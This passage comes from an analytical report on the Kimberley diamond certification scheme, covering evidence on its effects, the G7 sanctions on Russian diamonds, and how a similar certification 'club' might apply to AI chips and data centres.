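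A smaller reform would be to leave the accused government out of the decision. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe adopted this rule, known as "consensus minus one", in 1992 and used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia. In the diamond scheme it would work against an isolated government, but it would not have been enough against Zimbabwe, because its neighbours also objected.

A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's would better suit a dispute between blocs. The 2003 rules already distinguish between participants that produce diamonds, those that trade them and those that only import them, so that each group gets a turn as chair. A suspension could require a majority in each group, which would stop importers from outvoting producers without giving every government a veto. Adopting either rule would require the consent of every participant at the meeting, including those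 the present rule protects.

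## What the scheme changed, as measured

The narrow definition of conflict diamonds also affects how successful the Kimberley Process looks. Its supporters say conflict diamonds have fallen from between 4 and 15 per cent of the world's rough diamonds to less than 1 per cent. In 2013 South Africa's minerals minister, Susan Shabangu, put the conflict-free share of the trade at more than 99 per cent, according to Mining Weekly's *More than 99% of diamond trade is conflict-free*. Ernie Blom, president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, called the scheme "totally successful" at blocking the routes that conflict diamonds used, in Mining Weekly's *Bloody diamonds entering the market now only 0.2% of global supply*.

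These percentages are roughly right under the scheme's definition, but much of the decline came before the scheme existed, and the end of two wars could explain most of the rest.

### Where the 4, 15 and 1 per cent figures come from

Partnership Africa Canada reconstructed the figures in December 2006, as reported in IDEX Online's *PAC Estimates Conflict Diamonds at 0.1%-0.2% of Trade* (2006):

| Period | Estimated value of conflict diamonds | Share of world production by value |
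|---|---|---|
| 1996–1997 | $400 million to $800 million a year | 7 to 14% |
| 1999 | $255 million | 3.7% |
| 2006 | $9 million to $23 million | 0.1 to 0.2% |

The industry's 4 per cent is the 1999 figure, rounded up. Angola accounted for $150 million of that year's total, Sierra Leone for $70 million and the Democratic Republic of Congo for $35 million.

The 15 per cent figure is for the mid-1990s. Global Witness' *The truth about diamonds* starts from UN reports that UNITA exported about $700 million of diamonds a year in 1996 and 1997, a tenth of the world trade. It then adds an allowance for other rebels. Global Witness had published the same $700 million figure for those years in 1998, so the UN's figure may not be independent. Partnership Africa Canada's lower estimate assumes that UNITA earned half as much.

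So the two sides were mostly quoting figures for different years, though Global Witness was right to object when the industry presented 4 per cent as the peak. *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds* (Smillie 2005) also misapplies the 15 per cent figure by taking it as a share of $10 billion of annual production. That gives $1.5 billion, almost twice Partnership Africa Canada's highest estimate. Smillie probably combined a share from the 1990s with a later production total, since production in 1999 was worth only $6.8 billion.

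By 1999, before the first meeting in Kimberley, the annual value of conflict diamonds had already fallen by between $145 million and $545 million, to $255 million. That fall was about 40 to 70 per cent of the whole decline to 2006. UNITA had lost many of its mines by 1999. Angola and Sierra Leone accounted for $220 million of the $255 million, and the wars in both countries ended in 2002. Without those two countries, the 1999 estimate would have been $35 million, or 0.5 per cent of world production. Peace in both was therefore enough to bring the share below 1 per cent, even without certificates.

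The 2006 figure covers only Ivory Coast, because no other country's stones officially counted as conflict diamonds. A broader definition that covered the army's diamonds from Marange, in Zimbabwe, could have pushed the share back above 1 per cent. Zimbabwe's diamonds averaged $217 million a year in 2004–2013, or 1.8 per cent of world production by value, though not all of them came from Marange, according to Kimberley Process data compiled in *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024). The official share has been zero since November 2024, when the last restrictions on the Central African Republic ended.

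### The missing comparison

It is hard to tell whether any of this would have happened without the scheme. All of Africa's major diamond exporters joined at the start, so there are hardly any similar non-members to compare them with.

The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended before the Kimberley Process began. Eli Izhakoff, then head of the World Diamond Council, told a conference in Washington that the scheme had helped end them, but Golan doubted this. Izhakoff could have meant, more plausibly, that the UN sanctions and the campaign that led to the scheme had weakened the rebels. But Smillie thought Angola's 1998 certificates had been largely ineffective.

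Share prices offer some indirect evidence on whether sanctions ended Angola's war. Guidolin and La Ferrara's *Diamonds Are Forever, Wars Are Not* studied diamond companies with Angolan concessions around the death of UNITA's leader, Jonas Savimbi, in 2002. Their returns fell 4 percentage points below what the market would have predicted, while similar companies without such concessions showed no effect. Investors apparently thought peace would be bad for the companies already there, and they had not expected it. If sanctions had been visibly about to defeat UNITA, prices should already have reflected that. Investors can misjudge a war, but their surprise is consistent with the war ending because soldiers killed Savimbi.

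### Diamonds and battles in Africa

Binzel and colleagues tried to get around the missing comparison by studying small areas instead of countries. They divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres wide and kept 10,128 of them. In 689 squares, rivers could have carried diamonds down from volcanic rock as far as 600 kilometres away. The economists used this geological likelihood instead of actual mines because fighting can itself start or stop small-scale digging, and records of such digging are poor. For each year from 1997 to 2013, they noted whether a square had seen at least one battle between organised armed groups, according to ACLED, a database of political violence. They then estimated

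Y_it = Σ β_k (D_i × P_k) + φ_t + δ_i + ε_it.

Y is 1 if square i had a battle in year t, and 0 otherwise. D identifies the diamond squares, and P identifies the four-year periods before and after the scheme. The term φ removes anything that changed across the whole continent in a given year, δ removes permanent differences between squares, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β measures how much the gap between diamond squares and other squares has changed since 2001, the baseline year.

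In 1997–2000, 8.6 per cent of diamond squares had a battle in an average year, compared with 3.6 per cent of other squares. In 2002–2005 the figures were 3.8 and 3.1 per cent. The gap fell by 4.3 percentage points, from 5 to 0.7. The paper's main estimate is larger, at 5.5 points, because the gap was wider in 2001 than in the four years before.

The choice of baseline matters more in the paper's tougher tests. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the published estimate of the fall since 2001, in percentage points. The number in brackets is the fall from the 1997–2000 average, calculated from the same results.

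| Comparison | 2002–2005 | 2006–2009 | 2010–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Africa | 5.5 (4.4) | 6.5 (5.4) | 7.2 (6.1) |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | 2.8 (1.0) | 4.0 (2.2) | 4.5 (2.7) |
| Squares in the same country and year | 4.5 (2.7) | 3.7 (1.9) | 2.9 (1.1) |

The results for the whole continent look impressive on either baseline. Without Angola and Sierra Leone, though, the fall in the first period is at most half as large, and it could be due to chance under one of the paper's alternative ways of calculating the margin of error. The comparison within countries also suggests that the effect shrank over time, whereas the continental figures suggest that it grew. The continental effect grew partly because fighting increased elsewhere. Battles in diamond squares also became more common after 2009, but less so than in the rest of Africa.

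Binzel and colleagues conclude that the scheme caused a "permanent and significant reduction in armed conflict". They get similar results when they use a second conflict database and when they leave out areas suited to industrial diamond mining. Conflict did not fall comparably in squares suitable for river gold, which the scheme doesn't regulate, so the cause was probably not something that affected all small-scale mining. The true effect could be larger than the estimate, because many squares with the right geology may have had no diamond diggers.

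Timing is again the difficulty. The scheme officially started in January 2003, but the economists treat 2002 as its first year because negotiators had asked governments in March 2002 to start issuing certificates as soon as they could. The gap was already 4.2 points smaller in 2002 than in 2001, but Angola and Sierra Leone also made peace that year. Excluding those two countries, the gap fell by only 1.6 points in 2002, which could have been chance.

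Major wars in Liberia and the Democratic Republic of Congo formally ended in 2003, and both countries have river diamonds. Comparing squares within a country removes the effect of a peace deal only if the deal reduces fighting evenly across the country. If rebels had been fighting over the diamond fields, battles there would fall most when the war ended, whatever ended it. The paper doesn't repeat the within-country comparison without Angola and Sierra Leone, which would have been a more demanding test.

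The study is good evidence that fighting fell more in areas with river diamonds than elsewhere, but much weaker evidence that certification was the reason. Its main results also count only battles, so they would exclude shootings of unarmed diggers by soldiers, as at Marange.

### Why other studies disagree

Binzel and colleagues mention two earlier studies with different results. In a 2016 paper, Ian Heffernan found that the scheme reduced conflict. He compared countries that have river diamonds with a synthetic control group, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble them before the scheme. In 2017 Nicolas Berman and three co-authors found no substantial effect, but they were studying how mineral prices affect violence around industrial mines.

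The difference in mines probably explains much of this disagreement. Rebels find it harder to take a share of the output of a fenced industrial mine, so a certificate has less to prevent there. Diamond prices are also hard to use in such a study because stones vary too much in quality for a single price to describe them. Heffernan's method suits river diamonds better, but it compares whole countries, which makes it hard to separate the scheme's effects from those of a peace agreement signed at about the same time.

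The extent to which diamonds cause war is also in some doubt. Lujala, Gleditsch and Gilmore (2005), in *A Diamond Curse?*, found a strong link between diamonds, especially river diamonds, and the outbreak of civil war. When they added diamonds to standard models of civil war, the results were mixed. If poverty or weak government explains part of the link, even perfect control of the diamond trade would prevent fewer wars than the link alone suggests.

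### Trade between participants

Borsky and Leiter (2022), in *International trade in rough diamonds and the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, used a gravity model to test whether participation in the scheme affected trade. Such a model predicts trade between two countries mainly from the size of their economies and the distance between them. Trade in rough diamonds was worth more when both countries participated. The scheme also made armed conflict a bigger obstacle to a country's exports.

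The first result is a little less informative than it sounds, because the ban on trading with outsiders forced some business to move inside the club. But the increase extended beyond the big trading centres, which suggests that smaller countries benefited too.

The second result could mean that rebels sold fewer diamonds or that more diamonds left through neighbouring countries, and trade data look the same in both cases. In their 2021 working paper, Borsky and Leiter concluded that the scheme reduced the trade in "potential conflict diamonds". The published abstract refers only to diamonds from countries with internal conflicts, which is a safer description of what they measured.

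Even-Zohar (2008), in *No Gold Medals in Kimberley Games*, denied that the scheme's statistics were a meaningful data-gathering exercise. That is too harsh a judgment of their use for tracking broad trends in legal trade, but it is a fair warning against using them to measure smuggling.

### Sierra Leone's exports

Advocates of the scheme often cite Sierra Leone, where official diamond exports rose about a hundredfold in five years. The figures up to 2003 come mainly from the *Diamond Industry Annual Review*, which Partnership Africa Canada and a Sierra Leonean campaign group published in February 2005, except the figure for 2000, which comes from the Mail & Guardian. The figures after 2003 come from the Kimberley Process' *Sierra Leone*.

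| Year | Official exports (US$ million) |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.8 |
| 1999 | 1.2 |
| 2000 | 10.3 |
| 2001 | 26.0 |
| 2002 | 41.7 |
| 2003 | 76.0 |
| 2004 | 126.7 |
| 2005 | 141.8 |
| 2009 | 78.8 |
| 2014 | 221.7 |
| 2024 | 103.1 |
| 2025 | 19.5 |

Sierra Leone's diamond exports had already grown more than thirtyfold by 2002, before the scheme began. The country's own certificates, introduced in October 2000 under UN sanctions, may have contributed to this growth, but the Kimberley Process did not. Most of the increase in dollars came later, when exports rose by another $100 million between 2002 and 2005.

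The government's diamond office gave four reasons for the growth in 2004. Better security had brought people back to the mines, and De Beers had cut the number of its regular buyers, so more dealers were looking for stones on the open market. The Kimberley Process had made it difficult to sell diamonds outside official channels, and the UN ban on Liberian diamonds had closed the traditional smuggling route. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

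The value of Sierra Leone's diamond exports rose by two-thirds from 2003 to 2004, while their weight rose by only about 6 per cent. In 2003 the average exported carat was worth $117, which implies exports of about 650,000 carats. In 2004 the country exported 692,000 carats at an average of $183. Dealers may have started declaring good stones that they used to smuggle, or officials may have valued stones more accurately. Higher market prices and a new industrial mine would also have contributed, though the mine supplied only 11 per cent of exports by value.

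Recorded exports can rise through formalisation, the movement of existing trade into official channels, without any change in how much people mine or fight. Suppose a country's diggers find $200 million of diamonds every year. If dealers go from declaring 20 per cent of that value to declaring 70 per cent, recorded exports rise from $40 million to $140 million.

Exports can also collapse in peacetime. Sierra Leone exported two million carats in 1970 but only 48,000 in 1988, three years before the civil war began, because smuggling and corruption had shrunk the official trade. Its exports fell by 81 per cent in 2025, again without a war.

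Many diamonds still went unrecorded during the boom. Estimates of smuggling in 2004 ranged from $30 million to $170 million. The *Diamond Industry Annual Review* of 2006 cites an estimate by the Peace Diamond Alliance that Sierra Leone was producing $400 million worth of diamonds a year, nearly three times its official exports. The government had improved its control over the export office in Freetown much more than its control over mining along the rivers. In late 2004 it had 110 mines wardens and 200 monitoring officers for perhaps 120,000 diggers, and a warden's starting salary was about $300 a year.

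The government also received only a small fraction of the value of diamond exports. UN Peacekeeping described the exports as "Government income" and put them at $160 million in 2004. But the official export figure was $127 million, and a 3 per cent export tax on that comes to about $3.8 million. This was still a real gain for one of the world's poorest countries, which would have collected less than $40,000 at the same rate in 1999.

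### Angola, Sierra Leone and Zimbabwe

In Angola and Sierra Leone, legal trade grew after peace came. UNITA sold perhaps $700 million of diamonds a year at its height, and Angola's recorded production averaged $1.07 billion a year in 2004–2013. The government could certify these stones because it had won the war and taken over the fields. In Sierra Leone, a UN force of up to 17,500 troops helped restore the security that let diggers and dealers return. The scheme may have helped peace last in both countries by making it harder for a new armed group to sell diamonds, but neither country is a good test of this, because no rebel army has since held its main diamond fields.

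Legal trade can grow without such a change in who holds the fields, as it did in Zimbabwe. Recorded production rose more than tenfold between 2008 and 2012 while the army and its business partners kept much of their power at Marange. Judged by exports alone, Zimbabwe would seem to have done at least as well as Sierra Leone.

Strict enforcement may matter less than these weaknesses suggest. Binzel and colleagues cite a study of Sierra Leone by Nina Engwicht, who argued that the scheme can work despite poor controls if governments keep rebels' stones out of legal exports, formally or informally. This is a reasonable defence in Sierra Leone, where a smuggler who evades tax is no longer financing a war. It doesn't apply to Zimbabwe, where the people profiting from the violence belonged to the state that issued the certificates.

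### How strong the evidence is

The evidence is strongest for the scheme's effect on legal trade. Mitchell, who had audited China and Lebanon for the scheme, argued in *A more formal engagement* (2012) that its real success was to create a bottleneck at the point of export, where governments could tax diamonds. Sierra Leone's figures and the growth of trade between participants both fit this, although peace and higher prices also contributed. Mitchell added that a government able to collect the tax properly could get this benefit without guaranteeing the stones' origin.

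The scheme may have reduced fighting or made rebels' diamonds less profitable, but neither effect has been established. A former De Beers manager told a researcher that some rough diamonds became cheaper in Antwerp once the scheme made dealers afraid to buy them. Golan quotes an estimate that a 10 per cent fall in the price of commodity exports shortens a civil war by about 12 per cent in a country where those exports make up 30 per cent of the economy. But that estimate is for a fall in the price of all commodity exports, not just diamonds, and nobody has published a reliable series of the prices that rebels received before and after 2003.

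The scheme has never had to stop a rebel army as rich as UNITA from selling its diamonds. Mitchell made this point in 2012, when the only case was Ivory Coast. The ban there had no apparent effect on the trade, and rebels sold at most $23 million of diamonds a year, about a thirtieth of UNITA's peak sales. The Central African Republic has since become a second case, but smuggling makes it hard to tell how much income its rebels lost.

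## The G7 ban on Russian diamonds

Russia earns far more from diamonds than any rebel army has. UNITA earned perhaps $700 million a year at its peak. In *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025), the European Commission estimates Russia's diamond revenue at €4 billion a year, including about €1.5 billion from imports into the EU. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments wanted to cut off that money.

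The G7 could not ban Russian diamonds through the Kimberley Process, because its definition of conflict diamonds covers only those that finance rebels or their allies, and Russia could veto any change. By November 2024 the participants had failed three years in a row to address what the war in Ukraine meant for the diamond trade, according to the EU's diplomatic service. Britain's Foreign Office complained that Russia had blocked even a discussion. Russian diamonds therefore still qualify for Kimberley certificates, and India or the United Arab Emirates can lawfully buy them.

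The G7 governments (the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, Germany and Italy) and the EU banned Russian diamonds under their own sanctions laws, not through the Kimberley Process. The WTO's diamond waiver doesn't cover the ban, because it applies only to trade with non-participants in the Process, and Russia is a participant. If Russia brought a WTO complaint, the G7 governments and the EU would probably have to rely on GATT's security exception.

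### From direct imports to stones polished abroad

The United States banned direct imports of Russian diamonds in March 2022. But India cuts most of the world's diamonds, and customs rules generally treat a stone polished there as Indian, so American jewellers could still sell stones mined in Russia.

On 6 December 2023 the G7 leaders agreed to close this gap in stages. The first stage began on 1 January 2024, when the EU banned non-industrial diamonds of any size that came directly from Russia, along with jewellery containing them. On 1 March the EU extended the ban to Russian stones of at least one carat polished in another country. On 1 September it lowered the minimum to half a carat and added synthetic diamonds. The United States used the same dates and sizes for stones polished abroad.

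The EU applies the size limit to a stone's weight on arrival, whether rough or polished. Polishing often removes half or more of a stone's weight, so a Russian rough diamond of 0.9 carats might weigh 0.4 carats after polishing in Surat, and a jeweller in Paris could then lawfully import it. The limit spares traders the cost of documenting millions of cheap stones, but it also exempts much of what Russia mines.

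### Tracing one stone from Botswana to Paris

Suppose a mine in Botswana produces a two-carat rough diamond, which a trader imports into Antwerp. The Diamond Office there, a Belgian government authority, examines the stone and its Kimberley certificate. It then issues a G7 certificate and enters it in a registry. The G7 certificate is a 35-digit number that goes on the import declaration.

The trader sends the stone to Surat, where a cutter makes it into a 0.9-carat polished diamond. Under the original plan, a commercial traceability platform would record the stone before and after cutting, for example by scanning its shape, so that an official could match the polished diamond to the rough one. When the jeweller in Paris imported it, a shared G7 blockchain ledger would query the platform and issue a new certificate. The European Commission (2023) planned to test this system from March 2024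 and make it compulsory that September.

Unlike a Kimberley certificate, the planned system would have identified each stone and the country where it was mined throughout its journey to Paris, even after polishing. A dishonest trader could not have swapped certified stones for smuggled ones, because the smuggled stones would not have matched the certified stones' records.

But the first record would depend largely on the Kimberley certificate. If someone had slipped a Russian stone into the parcel before officials in Botswana sealed it, every later record would contain the same error. This is unlikely at a large industrial mine, but more likely in a country where dealers buy from river diggers.

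The EU has put the rough-diamond half of the plan into practice. Since March 2025 it has accepted mixed parcels of new rough stones only if the Kimberley certificate lists every country where the stones were mined. Anyone re-exporting such a parcel from the EU must also disclose all the countries, preferably on the invoice or in a declaration, according to GJEPC's *EU Postpones Full Traceability Requirements for Diamond Imports to January 2026*. The Dubai trader who combined stones from Sierra Leone, Angola and Congo could therefore still leave those names off a certificate for India, but not off one for Antwerp. The EU did not need a consensus in the Kimberley Process to make this change.

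The other half, linking rough stones to polished ones, has not become compulsory. In December 2025 the Commission acknowledged that governments were asking for different kinds of evidence and said it would keep accepting ordinary documents. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026) then set a simpler requirement. Since 24 April 2026, importers of polished diamonds have needed a signed statement that the stones were not mined, processed or produced in Russia.

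The importer must be able to support this statement with evidence such as invoices, transport papers or a laboratory's grading report. The Commission recommends records from a traceability platform but doesn't require them. The rules for polished diamonds are therefore closer to the industry's System of Warranties than to the planned ledger, although an importer who lies now risks penalties under sanctions law.

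### Objections from producers, India and Antwerp

A single checkpoint in Antwerp changed little for the EU's own imports of rough diamonds, because Belgium already handled 99.99 per cent of them. It mattered much more for stones that had no other reason to go there. For example, Botswana can sell a rough diamond directly to a cutter in Surat, who sells the polished stone to New York. The planned mechanism would have linked polished diamonds to rough ones that already had G7 certificates, as AWDC's *Antwerp Diamond Industry Welcomes Postponement of Deadline for Mandatory Traceability* explains. If the United States had adopted it with Antwerp as the only checkpoint, the rough stone would have had to go through Belgium before reaching Surat.

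The presidents of Angola, Botswana and Namibia objected to this plan in a letter to the G7 leaders in early 2024. They had a good case, because a detour adds freight, insurance and waiting time, and a government that supervises a mine can confirm a stone's origin better than an office in Belgium can. IDEX Online reported that the African Diamond Producers Association also accused Western governments of bypassing the Kimberley Process through their sanctions. Those governments did bypass it, but Russia's veto had left them no way to act within it.

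India worried instead about its polishers, who buy Russian rough diamonds and sell many of their polished stones to G7 countries. They would have to keep Russian stones apart from the rest and document both. In November 2026 India's UN ambassador, P. Harish, warned that standards for natural resources should not become "compliance burdens or disguised barriers to trade for developing countries", according to IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds* (2026). He was speaking about resource governance in general, but the warning fits the G7 measures well. A large exporter can spread the cost of tracing over many stones, while a small workshop may find it cheaper to stop selling to Europe.

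Antwerp's traders were unhappy too, although the checkpoint might have brought them business. In March 2024 more than a hundred local firms complained in an open letter that the new checks were delaying their goods. A year later AWDC called for equal enforcement across the G7. Belgium had also worried about uneven enforcement at the time of the Fowler Report. According to JewelBuzz, AWDC also complained that it was still unclear how the traceability system would work and who would run it.

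These objections led to several concessions. In June 2024, after De Beers and others called for more time, the EU postponed compulsory tracing by six months and exempted older stocks (Freedman, 2024, *EU Adds Key Exemptions to Russian Diamond Sanctions*). In February 2025 it postponed the deadline again, to January 2026, because of unresolved "governance issues" and the need to monitor differences among G7 countries (Rapaport, *EU Delays Traceability Rules, Requires Specific Mining Origin on Certs*). The G7 also agreed in late 2024 to work towards a second certification point, in Botswana.

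Stones that were already outside Russia when the relevant ban began are exempt, but importers have to prove this. The exemption was fair to traders who had bought Russian diamonds lawfully, but it created a loophole. Belgium runs a register of old stocks, but its use is voluntary. Without a full count of the exempt stones that existed in 2024, nobody can tell when they have run out, so a dealer with convincing papers could keep passing off new Russian stones as old ones.

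### The rules in late 2026

The bans on loose diamonds took effect on time, but the EU's ban on jewellery made elsewhere and its system for tracing polished stones did not.

| Measure | First deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on direct imports from Russia | 1 January 2024 | In force |
| Ban on Russian stones polished elsewhere | 1 March 2024 (1 carat), 1 September 2024 (0.5 carats) | In force |
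| EU tracing of polished stones | 1 September 2024 | Postponed twice; a signed statement and supporting documents are enough |
| EU ban on jewellery made elsewhere with Russian stones | 1 September 2024 | Postponed with no new date |
| End of the US exemption for stones that left Russia before the 2024 bans | 1 September 2025 | Postponed to 1 September 2027 |

The ban has a large gap because it lacks a rule on jewellery. A jeweller in Paris cannot import a loose one-carat Russian diamond polished in India, but he can import the same stone set in a ring made in India.

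The United States still bans Russian stones of at least half a carat, wherever they were polished, but it relies on importers' own declarations instead of requiring a G7 certificate.

The American exemption for older stocks was due to end in September 2025, but the Treasury extended it by a year (Diamond World, *US extends deadline for Russian diamond import ban by one year*). On 26 August 2026 it extended the exemption by another year. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* describes the second extension as a practical step to help traders document and sell their stones, and suggests that the exempt stones make up well under 5 per cent of annual world supply. But after two extensions in a row, traders have reason to doubt that the exemption will end at the next deadline.

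Antwerp is the only certification point named in the Commission's guidance of December 2025. The April 2026 regulation still requires importers to submit rough diamonds to a single authority and pay to send them there. It exempts stones if there is proof that they have already been through the checkpoint. The planned point in Botswana would not solve the problem for other producers unless they could use it or set up their own.

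*Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (RBC, 2026) reports the Russian finance ministry's view that the G7 had failed to set up a separate system for checking origin, and that Russia's large share of the market made one unworkable. The ministry has an interest in saying so. It is largely right about polished diamonds but wrong about rough ones, which the EU certifies in Antwerp.

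### Alrosa's sales and new routes

Alrosa, the partly state-owned company that mines most of Russia's diamonds, reported a 26 per cent fall in revenue for 2024, the ban's first year, to about 239 billion roubles. De Beers, whose diamonds the G7 had not banned, reported a fall of about 23 per cent, from $4.3 billion to $3.3 billion. The rouble weakened that year, so Alrosa's revenue fell somewhat more in dollars. Most of Alrosa's decline probably came from weak demand and competition from synthetic diamonds, which hurt both companies. The ban might account for some of the rest.

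Longer-term figures are just as hard to interpret. *From crypto bans to shadow fleet seizures, EU gets creative* (Kyiv Independent, July 2026) valued Russia's diamond trade at $2 billion, less than half of the Commission's €4 billion. The two figures may not measure the same thing. Even if the trade did shrink, the ban may not be the cause, since De Beers's revenue halved between 2022 and 2024 without one.

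Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexei Moiseev, said the trade had moved towards the Gulf states, India and, to some extent, China, according to Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026). This is consistent with Dubai's diamond trade, which reached a record $41.7 billion and 359.5 million carats in 2025, Al Bayan reported. However, that total covers all types of diamonds and is not broken down by origin, so the Russian share cannot be determined from it.

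The First Diamond Company, a Russian exporter, is more direct evidence that Russian exporters adapted. Former Alrosa employees founded it in May 2022, and the EU sanctioned it in July 2026, according to Vesti.ru's *Первая алмазная компания и ряд золотодобытчиков РФ оказались под санкциями ЕС* (2026). The United States had put Alrosa under full sanctions in April 2022. The EU took four years to sanction the new company, and setting up another exporter would take much less time.

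Boris Krasnozhenov, an analyst at Russia's Alfa-Bank, expected the EU's 2026 rules to have little effect because few rough diamonds were entering Europe anyway, according to Rambler's *В ЕС ввели отслеживание российских алмазов* (2026). If he is right, stricter checks in Antwerp would do little more to reduce Russia's income, whether Russian stones had left because of the ban or for other reasons.

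### What a club of buyers can do

Suppose the world buys 100 units of diamonds a year, 65 in the G7 countries and 35 elsewhere. Russia supplies 30 of those units, close to its actual share of production by weight, and other producers supply 70. The G7 can then stop buying Russian diamonds without reducing Russia's sales, because buyers outside the G7 can take all 30 Russian units and five from other producers, leaving 65 non-Russian units for the G7.

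The ban would have much more effect if the rest of the world bought only 20 units. Ten Russian units would then have no lawful buyer at the old price, and Russia would have to sell more cheaply, mine less or smuggle stones into the G7. The ban's effect therefore depends on whether buyers outside the club can absorb the banned supply. India alone accounts for 12 per cent of demand for natural diamonds, according to ANI. The example's invented figures leave out differences in size and quality, but rerouting is easier in one respect in the real market, because G7 buyers can still import small Russian stones after polishing.

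The same arithmetic casts doubt on Moiseev's prediction that diamonds will cost more in G7 countries because the ban restricts supply there. With 70 non-Russian units available for 65 units of demand, there is no general shortage. The price difference should be roughly the cost of proving origin, though it could be larger for particular sizes and qualities.

A discount on Russian stones would also make the ban harder to enforce. If Russian rough is 10 per cent cheaper, a polisher who buys a $1,000 stone for $900 gains $100 by selling the finished stone as Botswanan. At a 30 per cent discount he gains $300. He can lawfully keep both kinds of stone in the same workshop in Surat, and G7 officials have no right to inspect it. An importer in Paris who relies on the polisher's false invoice can then misstate the stone's origin without knowing it.

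The G7 has some power over polishers, because many of them value American and European customers more than cheap Russian supplies. A large exporter might decide to handle no Russian stones. But each company makes that choice for itself, and the Indian government has little reason to impose it on the whole industry, because Russian diamonds are legal in India and provide work.

Because it acted outside the Kimberley Process, the G7 was able to ban direct imports less than four weeks after agreeing to do so. The smaller club still had trouble agreeing on evidence, and EU sanctions require the consent of all 27 member states. The G7 can keep honest importers from buying most large, loose Russian diamonds, and it can make exporters disclose where rough stones were mined. To reduce Russia's income substantially, it would need India and the Gulf states to refuse the stones too, or at least to let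 inspectors check how their traders and polishers keep Russian stones separate from others.

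## What a compute club would certify and how

The G7 can check rough diamonds in Antwerp, but not what polishers in Surat do with them afterwards. A compute club, meaning a closed trading club for AI chips or access to them, would face a harder version of this problem, because most of what worries governments happens after a chip crosses the border. Its members would first have to decide whether to certify the chip, the data centre that holds it, or the country that regulates the data centre.

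### Who makes AI chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's 2023 share of advanced semiconductors in general at over 90 per cent.

If Anyone Builds It, a website that proposes an international treaty on AI, describes the other bottlenecks. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

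This makes production much easier to monitor than diamond mining. Inspectors could start at the few plants that make the memory and the processors, then follow the parts through packaging, testing and server assembly. They could also use the kind of test that catches excess diamond exports. Suppose a chip design needs eight stacks of memory per chip, and the memory makers ship 800,000 stacks for it in a year. The designer could have made at most 100,000 chips. If it registers only 90,000, inspectors can ask what happened to the other 80,000 stacks. Some will be in storage or in chips that failed testing, but the plants should have records of both.

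But counting chips doesn't reveal who they are for. CSIS reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC could have kept perfect production records and still not known who its real customer was.

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. Manufacturers need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, unless the chips' designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. This is a little like licensing diamond miners. The rule also affects friendly countries. For example, designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized" and need separate approval, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary of the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight.

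### How chips differ from diamonds

| | Rough diamonds | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few large companies, plus artisanal diggers (perhaps 120,000 in Sierra Leone alone in 2004) | One company designs most of them and one fabricates about 90% of the most advanced |
| Unique identity | None on the certificate, which describes a whole shipment | Recent chips can prove their identity cryptographically |
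| Ease of hiding | A digger can carry a stone in his pocket and sell it by itself | Easy to relabel and ship, but thousands running together need a data centre with a large power supply |
| Working life | Indefinite | A few years |
| Does it matter after sale? | Very little, since the rebels already have the money | Yes, because the owner or a tenant can compute with it for years |

The biggest difference between diamonds and chips is when the harm occurs. A rebel army profits when it sells a diamond, and the person who eventually wears it does no further harm. Selling a chip does no harm in itself, but governments worry about what somebody might later use it for, such as a cyberattack or the design of a biological weapon. That user can rent the chip over the internet from another country, in which case no goods cross a border for customs officers to inspect.

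AI chips soon break or become uneconomic, so a club could eventually stop tracking old ones. But *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that AI algorithms also improve, so developers need less hardware each year to build a model with a given dangerous capability. A five-year-old chip may therefore be more worrying than its resale price suggests.

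### Three possible certificates

A chip certificate would state that a processor is genuine, give its model, performance and serial number, and name its first lawful buyer. The exporting country's government would issue it, probably relying on the manufacturer's records. An official could check the certificate by connecting the chip to a computer. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* reports that existing processors can prove to an outsider that they are, for example, real Nvidia chips with the latest security updates.

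The United States already requires something similar for some sales to China. A January 2026 rule allows case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, but only if an independent tester in the United States first verifies their performance, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The test does not cover how the buyer will use the chips.

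A data-centre certificate would state that an operator has a certain number of chips, keeps them secure and screens the customers who rent them. A national regulator or an accredited auditor would issue it after counting the chips and sampling the customer records, and would have to repeat these checks regularly. The United States has no accreditation system for such auditors, as Avellar (2026) notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. It had an official list of trusted data centres, the Data Center Validated End-User authorisation, until the November rule abolished it. Nvidia has a private equivalent. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia must enrol in its monitoring programme to become official partners and get preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

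A country certificate would state that a government licenses chip exports, supervises its data centres and shares its figures with other members. Those members would issue the certificate by admitting the country and check it through review visits and trade statistics, as the Kimberley Process does. The United States already grades countries on its own. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister said the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. A club could require the same disclosures in all its member countries.

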